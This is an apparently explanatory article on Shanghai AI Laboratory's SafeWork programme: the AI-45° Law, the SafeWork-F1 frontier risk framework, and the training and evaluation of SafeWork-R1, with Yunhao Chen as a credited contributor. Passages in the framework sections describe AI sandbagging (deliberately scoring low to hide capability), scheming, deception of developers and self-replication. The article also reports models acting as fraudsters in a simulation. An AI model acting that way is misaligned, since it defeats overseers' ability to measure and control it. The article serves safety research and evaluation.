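# Yunhao Chen and Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork research on frontier AI risk

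## Yunhao Chen's role and the SafeWork programme

Yunhao Chen is an AI safety researcher and a core contributor to two technical reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, published in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests 18 language models for frontier AI risk, the severe and wide-reaching harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause or help to cause. *SafeWork-R1* describes how the laboratory further trained a model released by the Chinese company Alibaba to make it safer and more capable at the same time.

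Both reports belong to SafeWork, the laboratory's research programme on AI safety. They start from a principle the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that AI safety should improve as fast as capability. The principle can easily be drawn as a line on a graph, but it is hard to measure. Readers' views of the two reports will depend partly on how literally they take it.

### What is public about Chen

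Shanghai AI Lab publishes each report under its own name and credits individuals by role at the end. In the risk report, it defines a core contributor as someone who "made a substantial and consistent impact across the project", and it uses nearly the same wording for SafeWork-R1. Core contributors rank below leads, who each ran a sub-team, and above ordinary contributors, who took part in only some of the work.

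| Role | Risk report | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific director | Bowen Zhou | Bowen Zhou |
| Overall technical leads | Chaochao Lu, Jing Shao | Chaochao Lu, with Jing Shao and Yingchun Wang as co-leads |
| Core leads | (no such role) | 9 people |
| Leads | 5 people | 4 people |
| Core contributors | 15 people, including Chen | 41 people, including Chen |

Within each rank the names are in alphabetical order by first name, so Chen's place towards the end of both lists doesn't indicate how much Chen contributed. Only Chen, Hong Huang and Juncheng Li are core contributors to both reports, so Chen is one of the few people below the level of lead who worked substantially on both measuring dangerous behaviour and training a model to avoid it. The ranks describe a person's role on one project, not their standing in the laboratory. For example, Jingjing Qu is an ordinary contributor to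 the risk report and a core lead of SafeWork-R1, while Jiaxuan Guo led a sub-team for the risk report and was an ordinary contributor to SafeWork-R1.

There is no public record of which experiments Chen worked on. The risk report covers seven areas, and Shanghai AI Lab credits only one, the biological and chemical tests, to a particular group. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, ran those tests. A dagger in the author list marks Concordia's staff, and Chen's name has none, so Chen more likely worked on the other six areas. Chen's name also lacks the asterisk that marks people who had left the team by the time of publication. Neither author list gives individual affiliations, so it is unclear whether Chen was an employee of the laboratory, a student or a visitor.

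Version 1.5 of the risk report, which the laboratory published in February 2026, does not list Chen as an author. Chen may have moved to other work or left the laboratory, or the team may have divided the work differently, but no public information establishes which.

Chen has no known homepage, institutional profile or personal statement on AI risk. The name is common, so a paper that carries it can be attributed to this Chen only where the affiliation or co-authors confirm the match. More is public about the project's leadership. SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists Lu as "Lead of Safe AI" at the laboratory and describes his training, including a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge with joint supervision at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Chen has only one line in each of two lists of credits. Large teams produced the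 reports, so their claims can't be taken as Chen's personal views.

### The laboratory, Concordia AI and SafeWork

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI produced the risk report together, using the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (SafeWork-F1), which they had also written together. Three Concordia staff worked on the tests: Yawen Duan as a lead, Weibing Wang as a core contributor and Qi Guo as a contributor. It is useful to have people from outside the laboratory involved, but the report is not an independent audit, because the same two organisations wrote the framework and applied it.

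All 18 models in the risk report came from other developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). With SafeWork-R1, the laboratory evaluated its own model, so readers have reason to be more cautious about its conclusions on that model.

Shanghai AI Lab describes SafeWork as its "flagship AI safety research brand", with the vision "Make Safe AI". The laboratory criticises the usual approach to safety, in which developers build a model, find its faults, and add filters or further training to suppress them. It calls this reactive protection and wants instead to build safety mechanisms into systems from the start, under a risk management process that covers the system's whole life. Within the programme, SafeWork-F1 is the framework, SafeWork-R1 is the reasoning model, and SafeWork-T1 is the computing platform for training, which the laboratory had so far used only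 for a small version of the model.

Even people who want safety built in from the start may doubt that anyone knows how to do it. To the extent that the programme has a general answer, it comes from the paper that introduced the AI-45° Law.

### The AI-45° Law

Chao Yang, Chaochao Lu, Yingchun Wang and Bowen Zhou set out the principle in December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper of a few pages without experiments. All four belonged to the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI and later held leading roles in SafeWork-R1, whose team claims to have met the principle.

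The law is based on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A point on the graph represents a system, or the field as a whole, and moves as it progresses. Yang and colleagues hold that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, so that the point moves along a line at 45° to the axes. They accept some deviation "within a defined range" but do not define the range.

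Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a statement of what ought to happen, not an observed regularity like a scaling law in machine learning. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and new measurements can refute it. The researchers who proposed the AI-45° Law believe that capability has advanced much faster than safety, leaving the field far below the diagonal.

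Yang and colleagues call the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that are both powerful and fragile. As evidence, they survey the usual safety tools and their limitations. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, exposes particular faults but cannot cover the full range of threats. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails that developers add afterwards often make a system less flexible and less useful. Defences also tend not to transfer between types of model, so a technique that protects an image classifier may do nothing for a language model. Each of these points is fair, and together they support the claim that safety methods are patchy. They give weaker support to the claim that safety is improving more slowly than capability, because showing that would require measuring both rates, which Yang and colleagues do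 not do.

A system below the line has capabilities that its safeguards don't match, and this gap widens toward the lower right. Yang and colleagues place their red lines, the catastrophic outcomes that nobody should permit, in the worst part of that region, with yellow lines before them as an early warning.

They do not discuss the region above the line, where safety exceeds capability. On a strict reading of "the same rate", a system there has also gone wrong, which seems odd, since few people would object to extra safety. But a system can get there in different ways. Researchers might develop safeguards before models are dangerous enough to need them, which is plainly good. A model might refuse so many requests that it is harmless but close to useless. The laboratory treats this as a fault, since "unnecessary refusal" is one of the labels its annotators applied when preparing safety data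 for SafeWork-R1. A model might also do no harm because it is too weak to, and it would still appear on the graph with a very high safety score. In the risk report's simulation of fraud on a social network, Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, played the fraudster and defrauded 2% of the simulated users. Shanghai AI Lab attributes such models' poor results to a lack of persuasive skill and an inability to plan together.

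Yang and colleagues propose the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI as a way to climb the diagonal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They borrow the ladder's structure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with one rung for each of his three kinds of question about cause and effect: what goes with what, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened had things been different.

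- *Approximate alignment* corresponds to association. A model picks up human values from examples, through fine-tuning on well-chosen answers or through the removal of unwanted data from what it has learned.
- The *intervenable* layer corresponds to intervention. People or other models give feedback, inspect the internal workings and correct the reasoning as it goes along. Reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs receive scores and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, belongs here.
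- The *reflectable* layer corresponds to counterfactuals. A model examines its own reasoning, predicts the effects of its actions and asks what a different choice would have led to.

A second scale ranks trustworthiness in five levels, from lowest to highest: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In late 2024, Yang and colleagues placed most language models on the lowest level, including those trained with human feedback. They placed OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the second level because they judged it capable of a basic form of reflection.

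The ladder explains much about SafeWork-R1, which the laboratory trained to reason about safety and to check itself. It is less convincing as a solution to the problem of the diagonal, because it sorts techniques by type, and a technique from the top rung is not necessarily safer than one from the bottom. For example, a model that reflects on its choices may still make a bad one. Yang and colleagues leave testing the framework empirically to future work.

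### Two axes without a common unit

The deeper difficulty with the law is that a 45° line is meaningful only if both axes use the same unit, as they do on a map, where a kilometre north is as long as a kilometre east. Capability and safety share no natural unit, and neither has an agreed unit of its own. Yang and colleagues give no unit for either axis.

The angle of a model's path depends on the scales used to score safety and capability. Suppose a model's safety score rises by one point for every point of capability. Its path has a slope of 1 and follows the law. If someone scores safety out of 200 instead of 100, the same model's path has a slope of 2, and its safety appears to improve twice as fast as its capability.

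Converting both scores to percentages, so that they run from 0 to 100, hides the choice of scale without removing it. Shanghai AI Lab reports that SafeWork-R1 improved on its base model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones, and it presents this as an achievement of the AI-45° Law. Taken at face value, those figures give a slope of about 3.5, or an angle of about 74°. This does not count against the law, because the percentages depend on which benchmarks the team picked and how badly the base model did to begin with. For the same reason, an apparent angle of 45° would not count in the law's favour.

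The results depend more on what the safety score measures than on its scale. In the fraud simulation, Shanghai AI Lab placed ten malicious AI agents among 100 benign ones and recorded two rates: the share of benign agents that lost money, and the share of private conversations that ended in a successful fraud. The laboratory defined its safety score as 1 minus the first rate. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the benign agents and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defrauded 11%, so their safety scores are 0.59 and 0.89, and Claude looks much safer. The second rate reverses the order. Fraud succeeded in 60.2% of DeepSeek-R1's private conversations and 76.5% of Claude's, which would give safety scores of 0.40 and 0.24. Both measures are reasonable, but because the laboratory gives Claude a capability score above 0.7, Claude lies well above the diagonal on the first and far below it on the second.

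The population rate is probably the better choice here because it counts victims, whereas a cautious model that starts few conversations can have a high success rate in those few. But choosing it is a judgment, and each area of risk requires another. For self-replication, where the danger is that a model copies itself onto more machines than its task requires, the laboratory's score combines three quantities and weights two of them equally by default. The SafeWork-R1 report uses "safety" to cover value alignment and trustworthiness as well as protection from harm, so a model could improve on one of these, get worse on another and show no change on the graph.

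A weaker version of the law still holds: AI should not become less safe as it becomes more capable. This version concerns only the direction of change, so it needs a defensible measure of safety but no exchange rate between safety and capability. It is still a meaningful constraint. For example, Shanghai AI Lab's warning that newer models tend to score lower on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion holds whatever the angle of the line. Thresholds also avoid the exchange rate. A developer can decide that an outcome is intolerable and look for signs that a model is getting close to it without setting how many points of safety a point of capability is worth.

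## How the risk framework draws its red and yellow lines

Bowen Zhou proposed yellow and red lines in 2024, when he first presented the AI-45° Law at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the following year's conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI then turned the proposal into SafeWork-F1, a procedure that any developer of general-purpose models could follow, and released version 1.0 in July 2025. A later release, F1.5, is a new round of tests on more recent models and builds on the original framework without replacing it.

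### From identification to governance

Concordia AI lists six parts of the process: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. They follow the pattern of conventional risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a way to identify, analyse and mitigate safety risks. Setting thresholds before analysing a model makes it harder for a developer to move a line after learning which side of it the model is on.

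Risk identification begins with the severe harms a model could cause or help cause. On AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory sorts these harms into four categories by threat source, meaning who or what starts the harm.

| Category | Threat source | Areas in the 2025 risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation |
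| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine human control | Strategic deception and scheming; uncontrolled AI research and development; self-replication |
| Accident | Human error, or a model's misjudgement | None |
| Systemic | A mismatch between AI and existing institutions | Collusion |

The accident category concerns safety-critical infrastructure, where one failure can cause others. The laboratory tested nothing in this category, so a model could do well in all seven areas and still be unsuitable for running a power grid. The February 2026 update covers only five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion, the only systemic risk tested earlier.

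Loss of control has an active form, in which AI systems work against human control, and a passive form, in which people gradually give up oversight. The framework deals mainly with the active form, which is easier to test because a tester can watch for a model that copies itself or lies. In the passive form, every model might behave as intended while people stop checking the results.

The next step is to set a red line and an earlier yellow line for each risk. In the analysis stage, developers work out how a model could contribute to the red-line outcome and gather evidence on whether it can. They compare that evidence with the two lines and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how much mitigation it needs.

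Governance covers the arrangements that keep this process going. On the project page, AI45Lab recommends repeating evaluations periodically and keeping versioned records of them. Repeating them matters because a model's zone can change without a change to the model, for example when a developer connects it to new tools.

### How E-T-C analysis works

A red line describes a catastrophe, so action has to come before a model crosses it. Analysts use the framework's E-T-C analysis to find that earlier point. They start from the outcome and ask what combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability could cause it.

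A developer might, for example, set a red line for persuasion at a covert AI campaign that changes the result of a national election.

1. *Environment.* The analyst asks where the model would have to operate. The campaign needs a channel to many voters, such as a social network on which automated accounts can hold private conversations without the platform noticing.
2. *Threat source.* Someone has to want the outcome and have the means to pursue it. Here that might be a well-funded political group that can buy accounts and data about voters. A lone prankster would probably lack both.
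3. *Capability.* The model must be able to change people's opinions through dialogue, by means they don't recognise, and the change must last until they vote.

Together these put a yellow line at the point where a group of this kind, using this model on a network of this kind, could covertly change the opinions of a substantial share of the people it contacts. Nobody has yet swung an election at that point, but the main conditions for doing so are in place. The developer still has time to act on any of the three, for instance by detecting coordinated accounts, refusing service to the group or training the model not to manipulate people.

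The same capability can therefore carry very different risks. A persuasive model that answers questions about train tickets, with every conversation logged, is of very little use to the political group. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, the group can run the model on its own machines without that logging.

The three parts are harder to separate for loss of control. The threat source is the model's own tendency to undermine control, so testers have to find out both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do. Its inclinations can also distort the capability results. One of the behaviours in the 2025 risk report is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A model that sandbags well would get a reassuringly low capability score as a result of the same behaviour that makes it dangerous.

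The framework directs developers to connect the three parts using established risk modelling techniques. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a criminal gaining access to a model, and branches at each point where a safeguard may hold or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Other models represent how the variables depend on one another, so developers can update the probability of harm given new evidence, such as a failed red-teaming attempt.

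A failed attempt to find a dangerous ability should reassure a developer more if the attempt was a strong one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A strong red team would find it 80% of the time if it were there, and would never report it falsely. If that team finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. If a weak team that would find the ability only 20% of the time reports the same result, the probability falls only to about 17%.

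The framework's example variables for E-T-C analysis cover misuse, loss of control and accidents, but not systemic risk. This omission shows up in the 2025 results, where Shanghai AI Lab assigns collusion no zone because the relationship between a model's capability and risk isn't enough to assess it. That is a sensible reason not to assign one, but it leaves systemic risk, one of the framework's four categories, without usable red and yellow lines.

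### What each zone requires

In the green zone, a developer may deploy a model routinely but must continue to monitor it. In the yellow zone, it must strengthen its mitigations and control deployment, for example by restricting who has access. In the red zone, it must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has adequately reduced the risk.

The "and/or" allows a developer to suspend only deployment and go on training the model and using it internally. Suspending deployment may be enough to prevent misuse if nobody steals the weights, because outsiders can't reach the model. It is much weaker protection against loss of control, because a model could deceive its developers or copy itself without being released to the public.

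A developer must also still control the model to carry out these duties. Of the 18 models in the 2025 risk report, 13 were open-source, so anyone could download them. Their developers can stop offering a model but cannot recall the copies or monitor people who run it privately. Shanghai AI Lab places most of the 18 in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment. Only five were proprietary, so at least five models in that zone were open, and their developers had already lost the ability to control deployment. For open models, the lines can be effective only if developers apply them before release.

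### Scores and scenarios

Shanghai AI Lab defines yellow lines as "early warning indicators" in the report's abstract and as "concrete threat scenarios" in its introduction. In practice, the two definitions call for different evidence, though they could describe the same thing.

An indicator is something a tester can measure, such as the share of people whose opinions a model changes in an experiment. A scenario is a chain of events involving particular people, places and obstacles. The experiment provides evidence about the model's capability, which is one link in that chain. It doesn't establish whether a hostile group can get hold of the model, whether a platform would catch the group's accounts, or whether the changes in opinion last.

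A model's test score can overstate or understate how likely a harmful scenario is. A model might score highly on troubleshooting biological protocols when the would-be attacker has no laboratory. The risk might also be greater than a modest score suggests, if the model supplies the one step that an otherwise competent attacker was missing. Similarly, if a developer adds an effective filter, the scenario becomes less likely, but a test of the unfiltered model gives the same score as before.

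A score can still serve as a yellow line if there is an argument connecting it to the scenario, with reasons why that score implies that a given kind of attacker could succeed and a slightly lower score does not. Without such an argument, the threshold rests on intuition. The laboratory's test results on biological and chemical risks, for example, did not settle which side of the line most models were on. It could say only that it was unable to rule out the yellow zone for them, and that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling.

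Red lines have a similar ambiguity. Shanghai AI Lab describes them both as intolerable thresholds and as unacceptable outcomes. If a red line is an outcome, a finding that no model has crossed it could mean only that the catastrophe hasn't happened. Such a finding is informative only if it means that the models lack what they would need to cause the catastrophe, and judging that again requires a threat model. The lab calls its boundaries "preliminary", which seems right.

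One alternative is to draw lines around behaviour. The month the framework was released, scientists at a dialogue in Shanghai called for global red lines that are behavioural and verifiable. Concordia AI reports that the signatories included researchers from the laboratory and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Inspectors could look for violations of a rule against a model copying itself without permission, for example. Such rules suit loss of control better than misuse, because helping someone with chemistry may be harmless or catastrophic depending on who is asking.

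Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* instead bases its thresholds on how substantially a model would contribute to a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. For weapons, it uses "uplift", the additional help the model gives an attacker, and distinguishes between attackers with high and low skill. In principle, researchers can estimate uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. This comparison still leaves out much of the environment, but it is closer to the threat scenario than a model's score on a set of questions.

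### Who decides, and what binds them

According to Concordia AI, the framework is a self-described "guideline" for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that adopts it would ordinarily run the process itself and decide whether its own model had crossed a line. That is a conflict of interest, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous and the penalty is suspension.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has no commercial conflict when it judges other companies' models, as it did in the 2025 risk report, but it also has no power to act on the result. If it had placed one of Google's models in the red zone, Google would have had no duty under the framework to suspend anything. Concordia AI's monitoring platform has the same limitation. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" on the platform, but as an outside organisation,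 Concordia AI can't make the developers stop.

China's voluntary industry commitments do not fill the gap. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed a set that includes safety testing and stronger assessment of misuse in high-risk settings. However, Concordia AI notes that the text does not define the frontier risks it is meant to prevent, so signatories have no set line at which to stop. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, concludes that compliance with the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit is patchy worldwide, and that no Chinese signatory has fulfilled them.

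*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American research organisation METR, found that three early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations were insufficient. Under Meta's policy, the company acts if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. SafeWork-F1 is stricter on paper, because it calls for suspension first when a model is in the red zone and allows work to resume only once the risk has come down. But a company's policy is a public commitment about its own models, and customers, employees and journalists can hold the company to it. Companies can change their policies, though, and some developers appear to have weakened theirs in later revisions without a clear justification.

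There is little outside assessment of SafeWork-F1. AI Frontiers describes it favourably as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risk, and treats it as the laboratory's own risk mitigation strategy. If so, it is more than a guideline, because the laboratory also trains models and could be held to its own rules. Bowen Zhou's Tsinghua University page has an entry for Shanghai AI Lab's risk report, which claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted the work but names none of them. A developer's public commitment to follow the red-zone rule and let someone else judge when it applied would be better evidence of adoption.

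## SafeWork-R1: training a model for safety and capability together

With SafeWork-R1, Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to train a safer model. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that accepts text and images, and trained it with a four-stage method called SafeLadder. The laboratory claims that the resulting model is both safer and more capable than the base model, and that this satisfies the AI-45° Law.

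### What the verifiers score

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's answers. A simple rule is enough to check arithmetic, but not to judge whether a reply about self-harm is safe. The team therefore trained three other models, called verifiers, to do the scoring.

The *safety verifier* judges replies to text prompts, with or without an image. The team used GPT-4o to write risky questions from a list of 10 risk categories and 400 subcategories, paired them with images, and collected replies from two other models. Human annotators sorted each reply into one of six classes: a safe refusal, a safe warning, a safe answer with no risk involved, an unsafe reply, an unnecessary refusal, or an illogical reply. This produced 45,000 image-text samples. The team added 20,000 harmless questions so that the verifier would not favour needless refusals.

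The *value verifier* scores whether a reply respects ethical and social norms. Its training set has more than 80,000 samples from over 70 scenarios, such as patient privacy and insider trading. Each scenario contains a conflict of values, and the team paired good replies with bad ones.

For the *knowledge verifier*, the team began with about 120,000 questions in ten disciplines and kept those that the base model answered inconsistently. It then labelled new answers to these questions as right or wrong, and as certain or uncertain. Only answers that were both right and certain counted as good, because rewarding lucky guesses would teach the model to guess.

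A verifier's mistakes matter because the model learns whatever earns a high score. On the team's own test set, the safety verifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for GPT-4.1. That still leaves about one judgment in seven wrong. When the team read some of SafeWork-R1's conversations by hand, it found harmful answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. Training may have partly taught the model to satisfy the verifier, or the verifier may just miss subtle harm.

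### SafeLadder's four stages

SafeLadder begins with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate long worked solutions to problems. More capable models wrote many of these solutions. Where a question had a checkable answer, the team kept only solutions that reached it. The team also removed repetitive steps and balanced the kinds of reasoning in the data, partly to stop the model from getting stuck in loops of reflection.

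Next comes reinforcement learning on several objectives at once, which the team calls M³-RL. It trains general capability alone at first, and then safety, values and general capability together. The team chose this order because it had noticed that models tend to forget safe behaviour when training on harder tasks comes afterwards. It also argues that a more capable model understands a risky request better and so handles it better. Each answer receives a total reward:

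*Total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task*

The first term rewards attention to the relevant parts of an image, and the format term rewards setting out the reasoning before the answer. The task term covers safety, values, factual accuracy or instruction-following, depending on the question. The weights (w₁ to w₄) are similar in size, so no single term dominates. Because the terms are added, a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that safety and capability rise together.

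Training compares each answer's reward with the model's average reward for the same prompt. If the average is 0.6, an answer that earns 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that earns 0.4 becomes less likely. The algorithm, CPGD, limits how strongly a single update can raise or lower an answer's probability and penalises drift from the previous version of the model.

The third stage trains the model to reason more briefly. A model's reasoning can contain dangerous details even when its final answer is safe, and shorter reasoning gives them fewer chances to appear. For each question, the algorithm sorts several sampled answers by length, then slightly raises the rewards of the shorter half and lowers those of the longer half. If every answer has a reward of 1, the adjustment is only 0.025 each way. The team applied this method to general questions and not to those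 about safety or values, but reports that the model also did better on safety and value benchmarks than one trained without it.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some outside support for this. It found that short or template-based reasoning can make models about as safe as long and complex reasoning does. But this finding also complicates Shanghai AI Lab's larger claim that SafeWork-R1 has an "intrinsic safety mindset", because if a template works about as well, safe answers are weak evidence of deep reflection.

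The laboratory also cites what it calls safety "aha" moments as evidence for the mindset. These are points in an answer, often at words such as "avoid" and "remember", where the model's internal state suddenly carries much more information about a safe reference answer. However, safe reference answers probably contain a lot of cautionary language, so a model that had only learned to add warnings might show the same jumps.

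Finally, the model learns to search with calibrated confidence. It alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and states how sure it is. The algorithm maximises accuracy subject to a constraint on reliability, the share of answers whose stated confidence matches whether they are correct. Reliability has its own weight in the reward, λ, which the algorithm updates at each step:

*new λ = old λ × exp(β × (0.9 − reliability))*

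Here β is the step size. Whenever reliability is below 0.9, λ grows, which strengthens the model's incentive to express uncertainty.

Across four search benchmarks, the share of SafeWork-R1's answers that were wrong but given with certainty fell from 43% to 8%, while its accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate, at 50%, but was wrong with certainty 26% of the time. SafeWork-R1's reliability rose from 0.56 to 0.75, still short of the target.

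One drawback is that SafeWork-R1 often expresses uncertainty about correct answers. The published figures imply that the share of answers that were correct but uncertain rose from about 1% to 17%. This seems a good tradeoff for most users, because someone who trusted only the certain answers would be right about three-quarters of the time with SafeWork-R1 and just over a third of the time with the base model. That improvement is probably the most useful result in practice.

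### Safety results

The laboratory used four safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher is better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Malicious requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench (chat part) | Whether a request is safe in the situation shown | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Willingness to answer harmless questions | 91.2 | 99.2 |
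| SIUO | Text and images that are unsafe only in combination | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 89.2 |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four proprietary models compared, averaged 84.1. SafeWork-R1 also became more willing to answer harmless questions on XSTest, so its gains don't come from blanket refusal.

SIUO accounts for about half of the total gain in points. It has only 167 samples, according to *Think in Safety* (2025), so its part of the gain comes from fewer than 90 questions. That is far too many to be chance, but it is a small number of questions to base so much of a headline figure on.

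The headline average safety gain of 46.54% does not follow from the published scores. The average relative change is 53.9% on the four benchmarks and 48.1% when the two value benchmarks, FLAMES and M³oralBench, are included. On FLAMES, a set of adversarial questions in Chinese, the score rose from 39.1 to 65.3. M³oralBench, which tests moral judgment about images, has three parts. SafeWork-R1 improved on two of them and got worse on the third, and its average stayed below those of all four proprietary models.

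Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless replies to them 95.4% of the time in single exchanges and 90.2% of the time in longer conversations, compared with 79.4% and 60.6% for the base model.

The laboratory can also steer the model as it writes. At each step, the system generates four possible continuations, scores them for safety, values and knowledge, and picks the best. On 1,000 internal safety prompts, this raised the score from 77.1 to 93.8. Without steering, the trained model appears to do worse on these prompts than on the public benchmarks, though the two use different scoring.

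### Recomputing the capability gain

Shanghai AI Lab reports an average improvement of 13.45% on seven general benchmarks but gives scores for only six.

| Benchmark | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 67.2 | 70.9 | +3.7 | +5.5% |
| MathVista | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 | +1.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 59.9 | +19.5 | +48.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 | +9.1 | +18.0% |
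| GAOKAO-MM | 73.1 | 78.2 | +5.1 | +7.0% |
| IFEval | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 | −13.2% |
| MM-IFEval | not given | not given | | |

The first five make up the laboratory's main capability average, which rose 7.7 points, from 61.2 to 68.9. The 13.45% must be an average of relative changes. Seven changes that average 13.45% add up to about 94%, and the six known ones add up to about 67%, which leaves a plausible rise of about 27% for MM-IFEval. If the average were in points, MM-IFEval would have to have risen by about 67 points, which is hardly believable.

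OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, improved by 48.3%, which accounts for 6.9 of the 13.45 percentage points in the seven-benchmark average. The other six benchmarks average a gain of only 7.6%. OlympiadBench's percentage gain is so large partly because the base model's starting score was low. The same 19.5-point increase on MathVista would have counted as 26%.

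IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The laboratory says that the scores show "no significant drop", but SafeWork-R1 fails about 25% of the test, compared with about 14% for the base model. The loss in points is larger than the gain on any other listed benchmark except OlympiadBench. It could also affect safety, because developers control deployed models partly through instructions. If the score on MM-IFEval, which tests instruction-following with images, did rise by 27%, the decline may be confined to text. Publishing that score would help show whether it is.

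### The human study

The team recruited 243 people to talk to SafeWork-R1, its base model, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in random order, and 237 gave valid data. Participants chose from prepared cases on topics such as self-harm, discrimination and fairness, took at least five turns with each model, and then filled in a questionnaire. The laboratory concludes that SafeWork-R1 is comparable to the leading models and sometimes better. It treats the lack of significant differences from Claude and Gemini in reasoning quality as proof that the models reason equally well, but a real difference can also go undetected if a study is too small or its questions are too coarse.

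The boldest claim is that SafeWork-R1 "never" deceives users, while the other models sometimes do. This claim rests on text analysis of the conversations, for which the laboratory names two tools. LIWC counts words in psychological categories, and Tendimensions classifies the social purpose of a message. Neither can be used to check whether a statement is true or whether the model had reason to think it false. The laboratory does not define deception or give counts for the other models.

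Even if a perfect detector found no deception in 237 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. The conversations also gave the model little reason to deceive. The study supports only the conclusion that its analysis detected no signs of deception in SafeWork-R1's language.

### Did safety and capability rise together?

The laboratory's best argument is that the method worked more than once. It applied SafeLadder to three other base models, adapting the stages to each. For example, it skipped the supervised stage for the DeepSeek model, which had already learned from worked reasoning. All three took the same three tests:

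| Base model | FLAMES | XSTest-Safe | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.4 → 65.1 | 96.8 → 98.8 | 30.3 → 30.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 32.3 → 57.8 | 100.0 → 98.8 | 48.5 → 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 31.6 → 72.2 | 96.8 → 98.0 | 59.1 → 58.1 |

The DeepSeek version's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, another safety test, fell from 62.0% to 0.2%, while its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 67.1 to 74.2. These results are good evidence that safety training can reduce a model's capability only slightly or not at all, although many researchers expect a loss. The base models are less varied than they look because InternVL3-78B contains a Qwen language model, but the DeepSeek version is built on Meta's Llama.

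Showing that a trade-off between safety and capability is avoidable is easier than demonstrating the AI-45° Law. SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 points on the safety average and 7.7 on the capability average, so the two did not rise at equal rates on the laboratory's own scales. The laboratory's later paper *R²AI* (2025) allows temporary deviations from the 45° line, but warns that staying below it risks catastrophe and that rising above it may hold back innovation. On that reading, a model that starts below the line should gain safety faster than capability, but without a common scale for the two, nobody can tell where the base model started.

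The choice of tests also favours the laboratory. The team matched the safety verifier's risk categories to the evaluation benchmarks, so the training covered the kinds of risk that the benchmarks test. Members of the team also appear among the creators of two of the benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and FLAMES. This does not mean that the model trained on the test questions, but a developer can expect better results on tests it picks than on tests picked by outsiders.

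These benchmarks also mostly score a model's responses, and a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe when it acts. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six other models as office agents and found that capability did not predict safety. Claude Opus completed the most tasks, 63%, but tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, 23%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, 7%, and completed 53% of the tasks.

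A more basic problem is that SafeWork-R1 started from a model Alibaba had already built. The laboratory trained that model further to correct its faults, which looks a lot like the reactive protection the laboratory criticises. A stronger test would follow a model from its first training onwards. It would also compare joint training with runs of the same size on safety alone and capability alone, to show whether each helps the other. The team reports no such comparison.

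### Released weights and later work

Shanghai AI Lab has released the weights of SafeWork-R1 and its three sister models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders can run their own tests. It uploaded SafeWork-R1's weights in late 2025, months after the report. The laboratory's safety group has also released a scoring model, AI45Research's *SafeWork-RM-Safety-7B*, which appears to be the safety verifier. Nobody outside the laboratory seems to have published an evaluation of SafeWork-R1.

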